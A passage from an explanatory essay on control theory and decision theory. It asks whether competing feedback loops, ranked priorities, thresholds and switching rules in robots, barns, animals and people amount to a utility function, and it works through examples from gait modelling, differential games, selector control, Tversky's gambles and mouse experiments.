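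They then modelled a standing person as two rigid rods, one for the legs and one for the upper body, with motors at the ankle and the hip. Each motor responded to the angles and angular velocities of both joints. The researchers looked for the gains that best reproduced the average curves for the unimpaired group, the leg weakened by the stroke (the paretic leg) and the other leg.

| | Ankle torque per unit of hip angle | Hip torque per unit of ankle angle | Asymmetry ratio |
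|---|---|---|---|
| Unimpaired | 457 | 94.8 | 0.426 |
| Paretic leg | −97.6 | 2,390 | 1.13 |
| Non-paretic leg | 412 | −569 | 2.40 |

The ratio is the same measure of asymmetry that was about 26% for the original puck, applied here to the position gains. It does not depend on the choice of joint coordinates. The non-paretic leg has the highest ratio mainly because its symmetric part is small. Its antisymmetric part is less than half the size of the paretic leg's. The paretic leg's symmetric part is saddle-shaped on its own, so its gains are not those of a spring with a small disturbance added.

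As Shiozawa and colleagues note, the antisymmetric part rules out a potential function. Yet all three sets of gains minimise a cost over time, so a model can have an implicit utility in this sense without having a potential function.

However, the researchers assumed that the gains were optimal, because they considered only gains that an LQR would produce. They gave every joint angle and velocity the same state cost, and varied two numbers in the effort cost, which set the penalty on ankle torque relative to hip torque and the penalty on using the two together. A third number set the relative noise in the joints. All eight gains therefore depended on two numbers, and the search could not have found gains that don't minimise a cost of this form. The curves fitted well, with typical errors of 3% to 6% of the height of the centre of mass, but gains outside the LQR family might have fitted as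 well or better. The researchers also fitted group averages, so the results may not describe any one participant.

The fitted costs are hard to read as preferences. Ankle torque carried a lower penalty than hip torque in the unimpaired model and a higher one in the model of the paretic leg. The researchers attribute the altered coordination to possible damage to neural pathways, muscle weakness and changes in stiffness, so the higher penalty need not reflect a new preference for avoiding ankle torque. An effort cost inferred from gains reflects both a system's goals and the limits of its parts.

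### Loops that each minimise their own cost

Shiozawa and colleagues fitted the legs separately, so they could not study how the legs coordinate, and their models give each person two cost functions for keeping one body upright. More generally, several loops acting on the same variable might each minimise their own cost, which raises the question of whether they jointly minimise anything.

Game theorists treat this as a differential game, in which several players continuously influence one system. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies such that no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own policy. Take the runaway variable again, now with two loops that each have an actuator:

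dx/dt = x + u₁ + u₂.

The first loop minimises the total of 0.75x² + u₁², and the second minimises the total of 0.75x² + u₂². From the first loop's side, the second loop's feedback is part of the surroundings, and it changes a from 1 to 1 − k₂. The earlier formula then gives

k₁² − 2(1 − k₂)k₁ = 0.75,

with a matching equation for the second loop. There are three stable solutions, two of which are mirror images. The table compares them with the gains that would minimise the sum of the two costs. The variable again starts at a distance of 1.

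| | Gains | First loop's cost | Second loop's cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest sum | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Equal equilibrium | 0.93 and 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.87 |
| Unequal equilibrium | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

In every equilibrium the loops correct too little of the error, because each leaves part of it to the other. Although the loops are identical, one may correct three times as much as the other, and their costs do not determine which one does more. Weighting the two costs differently before adding them would not help, because a weighted sum that produced equal gains would have to weight the loops equally, and it would then give gains of 1.5.

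The equal equilibrium also fails Kalman's condition because its combined gain is 1.87, below the threshold of 2 for this variable. A single controller with these gains and the same weight on effort would need a state cost of −0.12. Each loop penalises error, but the pair acts like a single controller with a small reward for error. Gains of 1 each would leave less error and take slightly less effort in total. In the unequal equilibrium, the combined gain is exactly 2 and the implied state cost is zero.

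In some cases, an equilibrium does minimise a shared cost. If each loop's cost included the other's error and effort as well as its own, both would minimise the same sum, and gains of 1.5 would be an equilibrium. An equilibrium also minimises the sum of the costs if each loop has its own variable and neither affects the other. The third case is when each loop fixes its schedule of outputs at the start and never reacts to the error. Neither loop can then make the other do more by doing less itself, so the schedules that minimise 0.75x² + u₁² + u₂² form an equilibrium, even though each loop's cost is the same as before.

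Kricheli's master's thesis in computer science, *Differential Games for Compositional Handling of Competing Control Tasks* (2022), uses such games to design controllers. An engineer splits a single controller's output into several virtual inputs, gives each one a player with its own cost, and computes a Nash equilibrium. The aim is to spare engineers from having to set one overall list of weights when goals conflict. With one player, the method reduces to LQR. With more, it requires solving coupled Riccati equations, and no general conditions guarantee that a solution exists or is unique. Kricheli also notes that an equilibrium need not minimise the sum of the players' costs. He calls the equilibrium open-loop, the term for players with fixed schedules, but in his equations the other players' feedback is part of each player's surroundings, as in the table above.

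The main test is a simulated pendulum on a cart, with one player responsible for the cart's position and the other for the pendulum's angle. Kricheli compared the game with an ordinary LQR on five carts, each with a different pendulum, and recorded how long the system took to converge on a target in two tests.

| Mass of cart (kg) | First test: LQR | First test: game | Second test: LQR | Second test: game |
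|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 12.5 | 16 |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 16 |
| 50 | 5 | 3 | 25 | 16 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 33 | 16 |
| 200 | 8 | 3 | 45 | 16 |

The two controllers had different cost functions, and this alone could make the game look much better for heavy carts. The LQR's cost penalised force and torque, while the players' costs penalised the resulting accelerations. A 200-kilogram cart needs roughly 20 times as much force as a 10-kilogram one for the same acceleration, which raises the LQR's cost but not the players' costs. As the mass rises, the LQR's times would therefore grow and the game's would stay about the same, even if using a game had no advantage. An LQR that penalised accelerations, as the players' costs did, would have been a fairer comparison.

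The players on the cart also have little conflict, since each virtual input directly accelerates only its own player's variable. Kricheli says that the method works best in such cases, but a single cost would do nearly as well in them. The thesis's other example, a simulated quadrotor flying down a corridor, has more conflict. One player keeps the aircraft level and centred while another controls its forward speed, and the pitch command is the sum of their demands. The aircraft reached the centre and followed its speed target. But the second player's cost changes during the flight. When the quadrotor is nearer to a wall than to the centre, the penalty for flying too slowly is replaced by a penalty for moving forward at all, so even this player alone has no fixed cost for an observer to recover.

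## Strict priorities and thresholds in place of weights

When the quadrotor comes close to a wall, one of its players drops the speed target instead of trading speed against safety. Engineers often rank loops like this so they don't have to decide how much error in one variable is worth a given error in another. Strict ranking produces consistent choices, but in general no utility function represents it. Adding a threshold can make the choices circular, depending on what the threshold measures.

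### Ranked loops in a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm has a shoulder and an elbow and carries a tray on its forearm. The tray's tilt is the sum of the two joint angles. One loop keeps the tray level, and a lower-priority loop moves the shoulder toward a particular angle. At some moment, the tray loop commands a tilt rate of 2 degrees per second, and the shoulder loop commands a shoulder rate of 3 degrees per second.

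Robot engineers combine such demands with the null-space method:

1. Find the smallest joint movement that satisfies the tray loop. Here each joint turns at 1 degree per second.
2. Take the movement that the shoulder loop would make alone, which is 3 at the shoulder and 0 at the elbow, and remove the part that would tilt the tray. Only equal and opposite turns leave the tilt unchanged, so 1.5 and −1.5 remain.
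3. Add the two movements. The shoulder turns at 2.5 and the elbow at −0.5, so the tilt changes at 2, as the tray loop requires.

*Learning Stack-of-Tasks Management for Redundant Robots* (2025) gives the formula as

q̇ = q̇₁ + (I − J₁⁺J₁) q̇₂,

where q̇₁ and q̇₂ are the joint speeds that each loop would choose alone. The matrix J₁ converts joint speeds into the speed of the tilt, and J₁⁺ converts a tilt speed back into the smallest joint movement that produces it. The bracket removes whatever would disturb the higher loop. The movements that survive make up the null space.

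The shoulder turned at only 2.5 degrees per second, although speeds of 3 and −1 would have satisfied both loops. A longer formula in *Improving Redundancy Availability* (2020) finds this solution. It subtracts the 1 degree per second that the tray loop already supplies from the 3 that the shoulder loop requires, then solves for a null-space movement that supplies the other 2.

A third loop would have no effect on this arm because, as *Task Hierarchical Control via Null-Space Projection and Path Integral Approach* (2025) explains, a lower loop's demand projects to zero once the higher loops have used all the robot's degrees of freedom. When an arm has joints to spare, the method of projection matters. *Energy-Aware Hierarchical Control of Joint Velocities* (2023) distinguishes soft hierarchies from strict ones, which avoid conflict at every level by checking each loop against all the loops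 above it together.

Ranking makes influence run one way, so ranked loops tend to fail the symmetry test. Suppose both loops in the arm have a gain of 1, and each joint's error is its deviation from the angle that satisfies both loops. Under the simple formula, an elbow error drives the shoulder with a cross-gain of 0.5, but a shoulder error does not drive the elbow. As with the puck, no potential function exists, and rescaling the angles cannot create one.

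The method also selects each action based only on the present moment. *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition* (2022) describes a robot whose collision-avoidance loop outranks the loop that takes it to a goal. If an obstacle lies on the straight line to the goal, the robot drives up to it and stops. A detour would satisfy both loops, but it starts with a move that the goal loop never produces. So a robot may fail to reach the highest-ranked outcome even when its loops are ranked perfectly.

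### Selectors in a cow barn

Process plants more often rank loops with selectors. A selector receives the outputs of several controllers and passes on only the largest or the smallest. In *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, Skogestad (2026) designs one for a barn where a single fan controls both air quality and temperature. Carbon dioxide should stay below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature between 5 and 20 degrees. Each of the three limits has its own controller, and the fan runs at 50% unless a limit requires a different speed.

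On a cold day the limits conflict. Suppose the controller for the 5-degree limit calls for a fan speed of 20%, to keep heat in, while the carbon dioxide controller calls for 35%. A minimum selector compares the default of 50% with the 20% and passes on 20%. A maximum selector compares this with the 35% and passes on 35%. Carbon dioxide stays at 1,000 parts per million and the barn gets colder than 5 degrees. With the selectors in the opposite order, the fan would run at 20%, and the barn would stay at 5 degrees, but carbon dioxide would rise above 1,000 parts per million. Skogestad's rule is to put the selector for the more important limit last, closest to the fan. The setpoints and gains are the same in both arrangements, so an observer could not infer the priority from them.

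In a second design, the barn also has a heater, and the fan has two further limits for emergencies.

| Conditions | What sets the fan speed | Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | The default of 50% | Below 1,000 | 5 to 20 |
| Cold | The 5-degree limit | Below 1,000 | 5 |
| Colder | The 1,000 ppm limit | 1,000 | 4, with the heater on |
| Too cold for the heater | The 0-degree limit | Between 1,000 and 3,000 | 0 |
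| Coldest | The 3,000 ppm limit | 3,000 | Below 0 |

The design for this barn ranks limits, and each variable has limits at several ranks, so neither air quality nor warmth outranks the other overall. The ranking still implies an ordering of states. Of two states, the better one exceeds 3,000 parts per million by less. If they tie on that, the better one falls less far below 0 degrees, and if they tie again, the better one exceeds 1,000 parts per million by less, and so on down the list.

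Following such a ranking at every moment can still be a poor plan. Taghavian, Drummond and Johansson (2023), in *When are selector control strategies optimal for constrained monotone systems?*, study a minimum selector that always pushes an input as far as the tightest limit allows, as a fast battery charger might. They prove that for a class of linear problems this gives the highest possible total if each push affects the limited variables most immediately and less later.

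They also give a counterexample, which works with these numbers. Suppose a unit of charging current raises a temperature by 1 unit immediately and by 1.5 one step later, and the temperature limit is 1. The selector charges at 1 in the first step, then has to discharge at 0.5 in the second to stay within the limit, for a total charge of 0.5. Waiting one step and then charging at 1 would give a total of 1.

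### A consistent ranking that has no utility function

Suppose a temperature loop strictly outranks a humidity loop. The system prefers whichever state has the smaller temperature error, and compares humidity errors only if the temperature errors are exactly equal. This is a lexicographic order, named after the way dictionaries sort words by the first letter and then by the next. It is complete and transitive, so an agent that follows it is safe from the usual money pump.

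The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no real-valued utility function can represent this order if both errors vary continuously. Suppose one did. For each temperature error, take one state with a humidity error of 0 and another with a humidity error of 1. The function must give the first state a higher number, so there is a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different temperature errors cannot overlap, because every state with the smaller temperature error outranks every state with the larger one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every temperature error. But Cantor proved that the real numbers, unlike the fractions, cannot be listed in a sequence, so there are more temperature errors than fractions.

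Strict priorities violate the continuity condition. The system prefers a state with no temperature error and a humidity error of 4 to one with no humidity error and any temperature error, however small. When that temperature error reaches zero, the preference reverses. The controller's actions can still change smoothly, because the larger of two continuously changing signals is also continuous. The fan in the barn can therefore pass from one controller to another without a sudden change of speed. *Model based MIN/MAX override control of centrifugal compressor systems* (2023) lists this as a key advantage of selectors, though Skogestad warns that noisy measurements can make them switch rapidly back and forth.

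Debreu's result needs a continuum of states. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky notes that transitivity guarantees a utility scale when the options can be listed, even if the list is infinite. A digital sensor reports only a finite number of values, so a lexicographic controller that uses digital sensors has a utility function over its readings.

### How well large weights imitate a ranking

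Suppose both sensors read to a tenth of a unit and the humidity error never exceeds 10. If each state's penalty is 101 times its temperature error plus its humidity error, an extra tenth of temperature error adds 10.1 to the penalty, which is more than humidity can add. The weighted sum therefore exactly reproduces the ranking that puts temperature first. If the temperature sensor reads to a hundredth, the weight has to exceed 1,000, and for a perfect sensor no finite weight is enough.

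Weights also only approximate the resting point that strict priority produces. In the house with one valve and two radiators, both rooms had setpoints of 10, and the valve warmed the second room twice as much as the first. Strict priority for the first room puts the valve at 10. With squared errors, a weight of 100 on the first room and 1 on the second puts it at 9.81, and raising the first weight to 10,000 puts it at 9.998. The second room always has some influence, because squaring a very small error in the first room makes its penalty even smaller. Getting such large weights from ordinary loops also means raising the first loop's gain, which can destabilise the loop if its response is delayed, whereas the null-space method leaves the gain unchanged.

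If the penalty is proportional to the size of the error instead of its square, any weight above 2 on the first room puts the valve at exactly 10, as strict priority would. But suppose the weight is 3 and insulating the second room raises the valve's effect on it from 2 to 4. One unit of valve movement now changes the second room's penalty by 4 and the first room's by 3. The valve therefore moves to 2.5, which brings the second room to its setpoint and leaves the first 7.5 degrees too cold. Under strict priority the valve would have stayed at 10. An observer could use this difference to tell a ranking from a large weight, by changing how strongly the actuator affects the lower-ranked variable.

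### Thresholds and a cycle

Under strict ranking, a temperature difference too small to matter can override a large difference in humidity. A natural remedy is to ignore small temperature differences, and there are two ways to do this. The example below uses three states.

| State | Temperature error | Humidity error |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 4 |
| Q | 0.8 | 2 |
| R | 1.6 | 0 |

Suppose an agent chooses between two states by temperature if their temperature errors differ by more than 1, and by humidity otherwise. The temperature errors of P and Q differ by 0.8, so the agent goes by humidity and chooses Q. Those of Q and R also differ by 0.8, so it chooses R. But those of P and R differ by 1.6, so it goes by temperature and chooses P. These choices form a cycle, so the agent is open to a money pump.

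Suppose instead that any temperature error below 1 counts as zero. P and Q then both count as having no temperature error, and Q has less humidity error, so Q beats P. R has a temperature error that counts, so it comes last. The order is Q, P, R, and there is no cycle.

Whether a state is within 1 degree of the setpoint depends only on that state, so it keeps the same score whatever the alternative is. A threshold on the gap between two states depends on both of them, and closeness does not carry over from one pair to the next. P is within 1 degree of Q and Q is within 1 degree of R, but P is not within 1 degree of R.

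Feedback loops generally apply the threshold to one state at a time. A thermostat with a dead zone compares the room's temperature with its setpoint. If the room drifts from P through Q to R in small steps, the thermostat detects the accumulated error of 1.6, which a device that only compared each state with the previous one would miss. A system that continues its current activity until another is clearly better may lack this protection, because it compares options with each other.

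Cycles can also arise when the agent ignores nothing. Tversky considers an agent that compares two options one attribute at a time, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage using an increasing function, and adds up the results. He proves that with three or more attributes, the choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if every function is linear. With two attributes, the functions must be the same apart from a change of scale.

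A ceiling on how much each loop's advantage counts can break this condition. Suppose three loops have errors of 0, 1 and 2 in state A, 1, 2 and 0 in state B, and 2, 0 and 1 in state C. When two states are compared, no loop's advantage can count for more than 1. A beats B because it is better for the first two loops, and its disadvantage of 2 on the third counts for only 1. B beats C and C beats A for the same reason. If the ceiling of 1 applied instead to each loop's error from its setpoint, every state would have a total penalty of 2 and the three would tie. The ceilings on effort in the earlier examples were of this second kind, so those loops still had a cost function.

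### Tversky's gambles

Tversky designed two experiments to find people who use a threshold between options. In the first, the options were five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that printed the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles therefore looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but to choose the better chance of winning when comparing a with e.

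He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the 8 who showed signs of this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles a total of 20 times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students made majority choices that violated transitivity. Statistical tests rejected transitivity for five students and the threshold rule for one.

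The spacing of the gambles affected how many people showed the circular pattern, as the threshold rule predicts. Tversky gave three sets of gambles to 36 other students. Thirteen showed the pattern with the original set. Only 6 did when the differences in probability were doubled, which made them easier to notice, and 8 did when the differences between the prizes were smaller.

In the second experiment, 36 students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which is a good reason to ignore small differences. He selected 15 students and spaced the applicants' scores to suit each student's apparent threshold. Choices were circular in 30.7% of all sets of three applicants. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9%,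 and the threshold rule predicted 30.2%. None of the students realised that their choices were circular, and a few emphatically denied it.

Tversky selected his participants, so his experiments were not meant to show how common cycles are. Critics have also questioned whether the experiments show cycles. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain that the conclusion remained controversial because Tversky's statistics did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider his data and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity is lacking.

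Majority choices can form a cycle even when a person ranks the gambles consistently on every trial, if the ranking changes from trial to trial. If the student above chose this way, the four percentages for neighbouring gambles, minus the percentage for a over e, should total no more than 300. The total is 310, but with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily account for the extra 10.

Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests and found that few people's choices fitted any threshold rule of this type. The most common patterns fitted a model that gives each gamble its own value, so it cannot produce cycles. I think some people may follow a threshold rule when small differences are hard to see, but I don't think it describes choice in general. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares explanations in which one attribute overrides another with explanations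 in which the attributes trade off. Tversky's theorem allows cycles of both kinds.

### Simon's organism with several needs

In 1956 Herbert Simon argued that an organism can meet several needs without weighing them against each other. His organism lives on a network of paths, with food at a few random junctions. It explores at random until it sees food, goes to it and eats, and rests if it has time left over. Franks, in *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies*, sets out the calculation of its chances. Let p be the proportion of junctions with food, d the number of paths leading on from each junction, v the number of moves ahead that the organism can see, and H the number of moves it can make between meals without starving. Each move brings dᵛ new junctions into view. The organism must see food within H − v moves to have time to reach it, so its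 chance of starving before the next meal is

(1 − p)^((H − v) × dᵛ).

Suppose one junction in 10,000 has food, d is 10, v is 3, and H − v is 100. Each move reveals 1,000 junctions and has a 9.5% chance of revealing food. The chance of seeing none in 100 moves is about 1 in 22,000. It falls to about 1 in 600,000 with 133 moves, and to less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ with 100 moves if the organism sees four moves ahead instead of three. An organism that could find food only by landing on it would have about a 1% chance of finding any in 100 moves.

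Additional needs compete for the organism's time. If it also needs water, which is as rare as food, and spends half of its 100 moves looking for each, the chance that one of the searches fails rises to about 1 in 75. Doubling both stores restores the original odds for each need. The organism therefore needs stores large enough to last through its searches, but it doesn't need a rate of exchange between food and water.

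Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, describes how priority passes between needs. A need that arises while the organism is busy joins a queue. Each drive grows with the time since the organism last satisfied it, and generally grows faster if the organism's store of what it needs is small. When a drive passes a threshold, the need becomes urgent and interrupts whatever the organism is doing.

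Suppose a full store of food lasts 60 hours and a full store of water lasts 20. Each need joins the queue when its store is half empty and becomes urgent when it is 80% empty. An organism that last ate 40 hours ago and drank 18 hours ago has been waiting 10 hours for food and 8 for water. A simple queue would send it to look for food, although it has only 2 hours of water left. The interrupt sends it to water first, because the water store is 90% empty and the food store only 67%.

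Simon concluded that we don't need to postulate a utility function for such an organism, or any procedure for calculating rates of substitution between its wants. He is right about the mechanism, since nothing in the organism computes or compares utilities. But his rule may still imply a preference ordering. In a simplified version, the organism always refills whichever store is emptier as a proportion of its capacity. It then acts as if it were maximising a utility function equal to the fraction left in its emptiest store.

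The choices fit other functions equally well, including the total emptiness of all the stores. These functions can rank partial refills differently. If food is 80% depleted and water 70%, refilling the food store completely leaves the stores 0% and 70% empty, while refilling each by 30 percentage points leaves them 50% and 40% empty. The complete refill gives the lower total emptiness, but the partial refills leave the emptiest store less empty. Simon's organism never faces this choice because each find satisfies one need completely, so its behaviour implies an ordering but not a rate of exchange between needs.

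The full rule, with its queue and interrupts, also ranks needs consistently at any given moment. Each need has a score made up of whether it is urgent and how long it has waited, and the organism compares these scores lexicographically, urgency first. If two needs are both urgent, it could serve the one that has waited longer. The urgency threshold, like the dead zone, applies to each need separately, so it creates no cycle.

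There is some evidence that real consumption works more like a system of strict priorities and thresholds than a weighted compromise. Kagel, Dwyer and Battalio (1985), in *Bliss points vs. minimum needs*, compared two models using data on food and fluid consumption. In one, an organism minimises its distance from an ideal combination. In the other, it meets its minimum needs first and can then divide its consumption in any way. The second model fitted better. Kagel and colleagues treat both models as preference structures, so they count putting needs first as one way of having preferences.

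Simon's rule for choosing among options with several values is harder to turn into a useful ordering. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), he considers someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness, with no common scale. The person sets a satisfactory level for each value and accepts the first job that reaches all of them. Fixed levels imply a complete and transitive ordering, with a utility of 1 for every satisfactory job and 0 for every other job. But this ordering is very coarse. It predicts that the person will not take an unsatisfactory job when a satisfactory one is available, but not which satisfactory job they will take, because that depends on the order in which they find the jobs.

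Simon suggests that the levels may also change, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. In his example, someone selling a house considers $15,000 an acceptable price. If the seller refuses an offer of $14,000 in the first week, sees no better offer for a month and then accepts $14,000, no fixed ranking of prices fits both decisions. A ranking that also depended on how long the search had lasted could fit them, but it would have to specify in advance how fast the acceptable price falls.

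## One drive at a time: switching and memory

An animal can't eat in one place while it drinks in another, so its loops have to take turns. A simplified version of Simon's organism always refills whichever store is emptier, a rule that ignores the distance between food and water. Depending on how the loops take turns, the animal's present needs may not be enough to predict what it does next.

### The largest error takes the body

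Winner-take-all arbitration lets one loop at a time control the whole body. In Humphrys's *Towards self-organising action selection*, each of a robot's loops proposes an action with a weight, and the robot carries out the action with the largest weight without blending in the others. The simplest weight is the loop's gain times its error.

If switching takes no time or effort, this rule has an implicit cost function, ½k₁x₁² + ½k₂x₂², where x₁ is hunger, x₂ is thirst, and k₁ and k₂ are their gains. If eating lowers hunger at a rate g, the function falls at the rate g × k₁x₁, and drinking at the same rate lowers it at g × k₂x₂. Serving the larger weighted error therefore reduces it fastest. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, cite a proof that, with equal gains, this is also the best plan over time.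 The animal serves the larger need until the two are equal, then keeps them equal.

That plan fails when food and water are far apart. Suppose each mouthful takes a minute and removes 1 unit of hunger or thirst, the walk between food and water takes 4 minutes, and neither need grows in the meantime. An animal at the food has a hunger of 10 and a thirst of 9.5. After one bite its hunger is 9, so thirst is now the larger need and it walks to the water. After one drink its thirst is 8.5, so hunger is larger again and it walks back. It spends 4 minutes walking for every minute of eating or drinking, even though it always acts on the larger need. Animal behaviour researchers call this dithering.

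The usual remedy is to have the animal change activity only if the other error exceeds the one it is acting on by a margin, here at least 2.

| Rule | Walks | Minutes until both needs are met | Sum of squared needs if a predator interrupts after 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 19 | 95.5 | 136 |
| Margin of 2 | 4 | 35.5 | 69 |
| Finish eating, then drink | 1 | 23.5 | 90 |

Fully satisfying one need before the other is quickest overall, but an early interruption then leaves the animal very thirsty. The best margin therefore depends on the length of the walk and the risk of interruption.

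With a margin, the same needs can produce two different choices. At a hunger of 5 and a thirst of 6, an animal that is drinking goes on drinking, but one that is eating goes on eating, because thirst leads by less than the margin. The animal's choice is path dependent, so someone who knew only its hunger and thirst could not predict it.

### Persistence in models and robots

*Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024) lists persistence among the requirements for selecting actions well. It describes a robot that forages for small cylinders in an arena, driven by simulated hunger and fear. A model of the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain) selects among five behaviours based on the salience of each, which is a weighted sum of sensory and motivational signals. A behaviour under way also receives a "busy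 signal" that raises its salience, which has the same effect as a margin.

The robot also shows that selecting and blending can be two settings of one mechanism. When the researchers raised the level of simulated dopamine, the losing behaviours began to distort the robot's movements, and the robot sometimes switched between behaviours more often. At very low dopamine levels, it could not start moving.

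Marshall and colleagues studied persistence that comes from inhibition between drives. They give each need a motivation, which follows the deficit but is a separate variable. In a simplified form of their model, which leaves out a term for how fast the deficit is changing, the motivation to eat changes at the rate

d × (x₁ − v₁) − i × v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the motivations to eat and drink, d is the rate at which a motivation decays towards its deficit, and i is the strength of inhibition. A matching equation governs the motivation to drink. When the two deficits are equal, the difference between the motivations grows at i − d times its present size. If inhibition is stronger than decay, even a tiny lead grows until the losing motivation reaches zero.

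If the motivations adjust much faster than the deficits, the losing motivation stays at zero until d × x₂ exceeds i × x₁. With d at 2 and i at 3, an eating animal therefore continues until its hunger falls below two-thirds of its thirst. At a hunger of 5 and a thirst of 6, the animal keeps eating under both this ratio and the margin of 2. At 15 and 18, it would switch under the margin of 2 but not under the ratio, so an experiment could tell the two rules apart.

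Marshall and colleagues simulated an animal travelling between food and water, and varied the travel time and the chance of interruption over a tenfold range. In every case, the best settings had inhibition between the drives that was stronger than the decay. The exact values mattered little. Performance everywhere in the favourable region was within 3% of the best they found, while the gap between the best and worst settings averaged a little over 12%. Natural selection might therefore favour persistence without closely determining its strength.

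They also cite several experiments in which animals made longer visits and switched less often when researchers moved food sources further apart. A margin fitted at one distance would therefore give wrong predictions at another. A cost function over time that included travel could predict the change.

### Mice that were both hungry and thirsty

In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) removed the need to travel between food and water. They restricted the food and water of 15 mice, held each mouse's head still and placed two spouts within equal reach of its mouth. One spout gave water and the other a salted liquid food. On two-thirds of trials, an odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which it received. Each reward was about 5 microlitres, so a mouse made hundreds of choices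 before it was full.

In 22 sessions, the mice chose the same reward many times in a row and then suddenly switched. This matched none of the three strategies the researchers compared. A mouse that ranked its needs would satisfy one completely before turning to the other. A mouse that served the larger need would first even them out and then alternate regularly. A mouse that chose at random would show no order.

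When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time. The lengths of the runs were consistent with a constant chance of about 6% that a run would end at each choice, which implies an average run of about 16 choices. Thirstier mice chose water more often, but the last choice predicted the next one significantly better than the needs did.

A fixed margin does not explain this pattern. With a margin of 2, the animal walking between food and water took five mouthfuls on both its second and third visits, because it needed the same number each time to move the gap from one limit to the other. The mice's runs varied far more. Travel cannot explain the persistence either, since the experiment involved none, although mice may carry into the laboratory a habit that saves travel elsewhere.

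The measure of need is a weakness. Richman and colleagues defined a mouse's thirst at any moment as the amount of water it would go on to collect before it stopped. If this measure is noisy, that could partly explain why the last choice looks like the better predictor. A second experiment avoids the problem by changing thirst directly. The researchers used light to activate thirst neurons for 10 seconds at a time in two mice that were hungry but not thirsty. In some of the 69 trials the mice switched to water, and in others they kept eating. When they switched, they tended to keep choosing water for at least 10 seconds after the light went off.

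Recordings from seven mice suggest that the memory is held in ongoing neural activity. In the second before the odour, when the mouse did not know whether a reward would be available, about 20% of the neurons carried information about its coming choice. This activity predicted the choice about as well after unrewarded trials as after rewarded ones, so it was not simply a trace of the last drink or meal. The predictions became less accurate just before a switch.

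Richman and colleagues model this activity as a ball that moves at random on a landscape with one well for food and another for water. Hunger and thirst deepen the wells. The ball usually stays in one well, but noise sometimes carries it over the ridge into the other. With three fitted parameters, the model reproduces the persistence, the random switches and the mixed response to the light.

The landscape is a potential function of the brain's state, whereas the heater's potential was a function of room temperature. If the landscape stayed fixed for long enough, the share of time the ball spent in each well would depend only on the landscape's shape and the amount of noise, not on where the ball started. Long-run averages could therefore reveal a stable balance between food and water even though single choices depended on history. In the experiment, the wells became shallower as the mice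 ate and drank, so such averages would be hard to collect.

*Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* examines how a need changes the response to a cue. Eleven mice learned that one tone signaled food and another signaled water while they were short of both. The researchers then tested them when they were short of only one. Each tone offered a single reward, so the mice never had to choose between needs, and the experiment can help explain how a loop acquires its weight but not how an animal settles a conflict.

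### Governors that vote

*The Mind in the Wheel* (Slime Mold Time Mold, 2025) proposes a theory of human motivation in which feedback loops vote on what to do. It calls these loops governors, and there are governors for drives such as hunger, pain, fear and loneliness. A governor has more votes when its error is larger, and it casts them for actions it predicts will reduce that error. It can also vote against an action that would increase its error, which is why people avoid a hot stove before it has burned them. A gate removes votes below some minimum, so a slightly hungry person stays at home. The action with the most votes wins if its lead is large enough. This is not quite winner-take-all, because a person can do two things at once, such as chewing and driving, if they don't need the same parts of the body.

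Slime Mold Time Mold argues that people often fail to do what would make them happy because no governor drives them to seek happiness. The series also treats differences in personality as differences in the governors' strength, which is equivalent to a thermostat's gain.

Unlike a switching margin, the required lead does not favour the current activity. With a required lead of 2, a person with a hunger of 5 and a thirst of 6 would neither eat nor drink, whatever they had been doing. If both needs grew at the same rate, the deadlock would never end. The series describes its model as largely convergent with a 1999 model of the basal ganglia by Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney. But Prescott's later robot resolves close contests by favouring the action under way, and the mice behaved more like the robot.

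The theory's account of anxiety depends on a detail it leaves open. Slime Mold Time Mold describes someone at a party with 40 votes for staying and 45 for going home, when an action needs a lead of more than 10. The person hovers at the edge of the room until tiredness raises the vote for going home to 51. If depression halves all the votes but the required lead stays the same, the totals are 20 and 22.5. Tiredness then has to add more than 7.5 votes instead of more than 5, and each vote takes twice as much tiredness. Depressed people would therefore spend longer in deadlock, which might explain why depression and anxiety often occur together.

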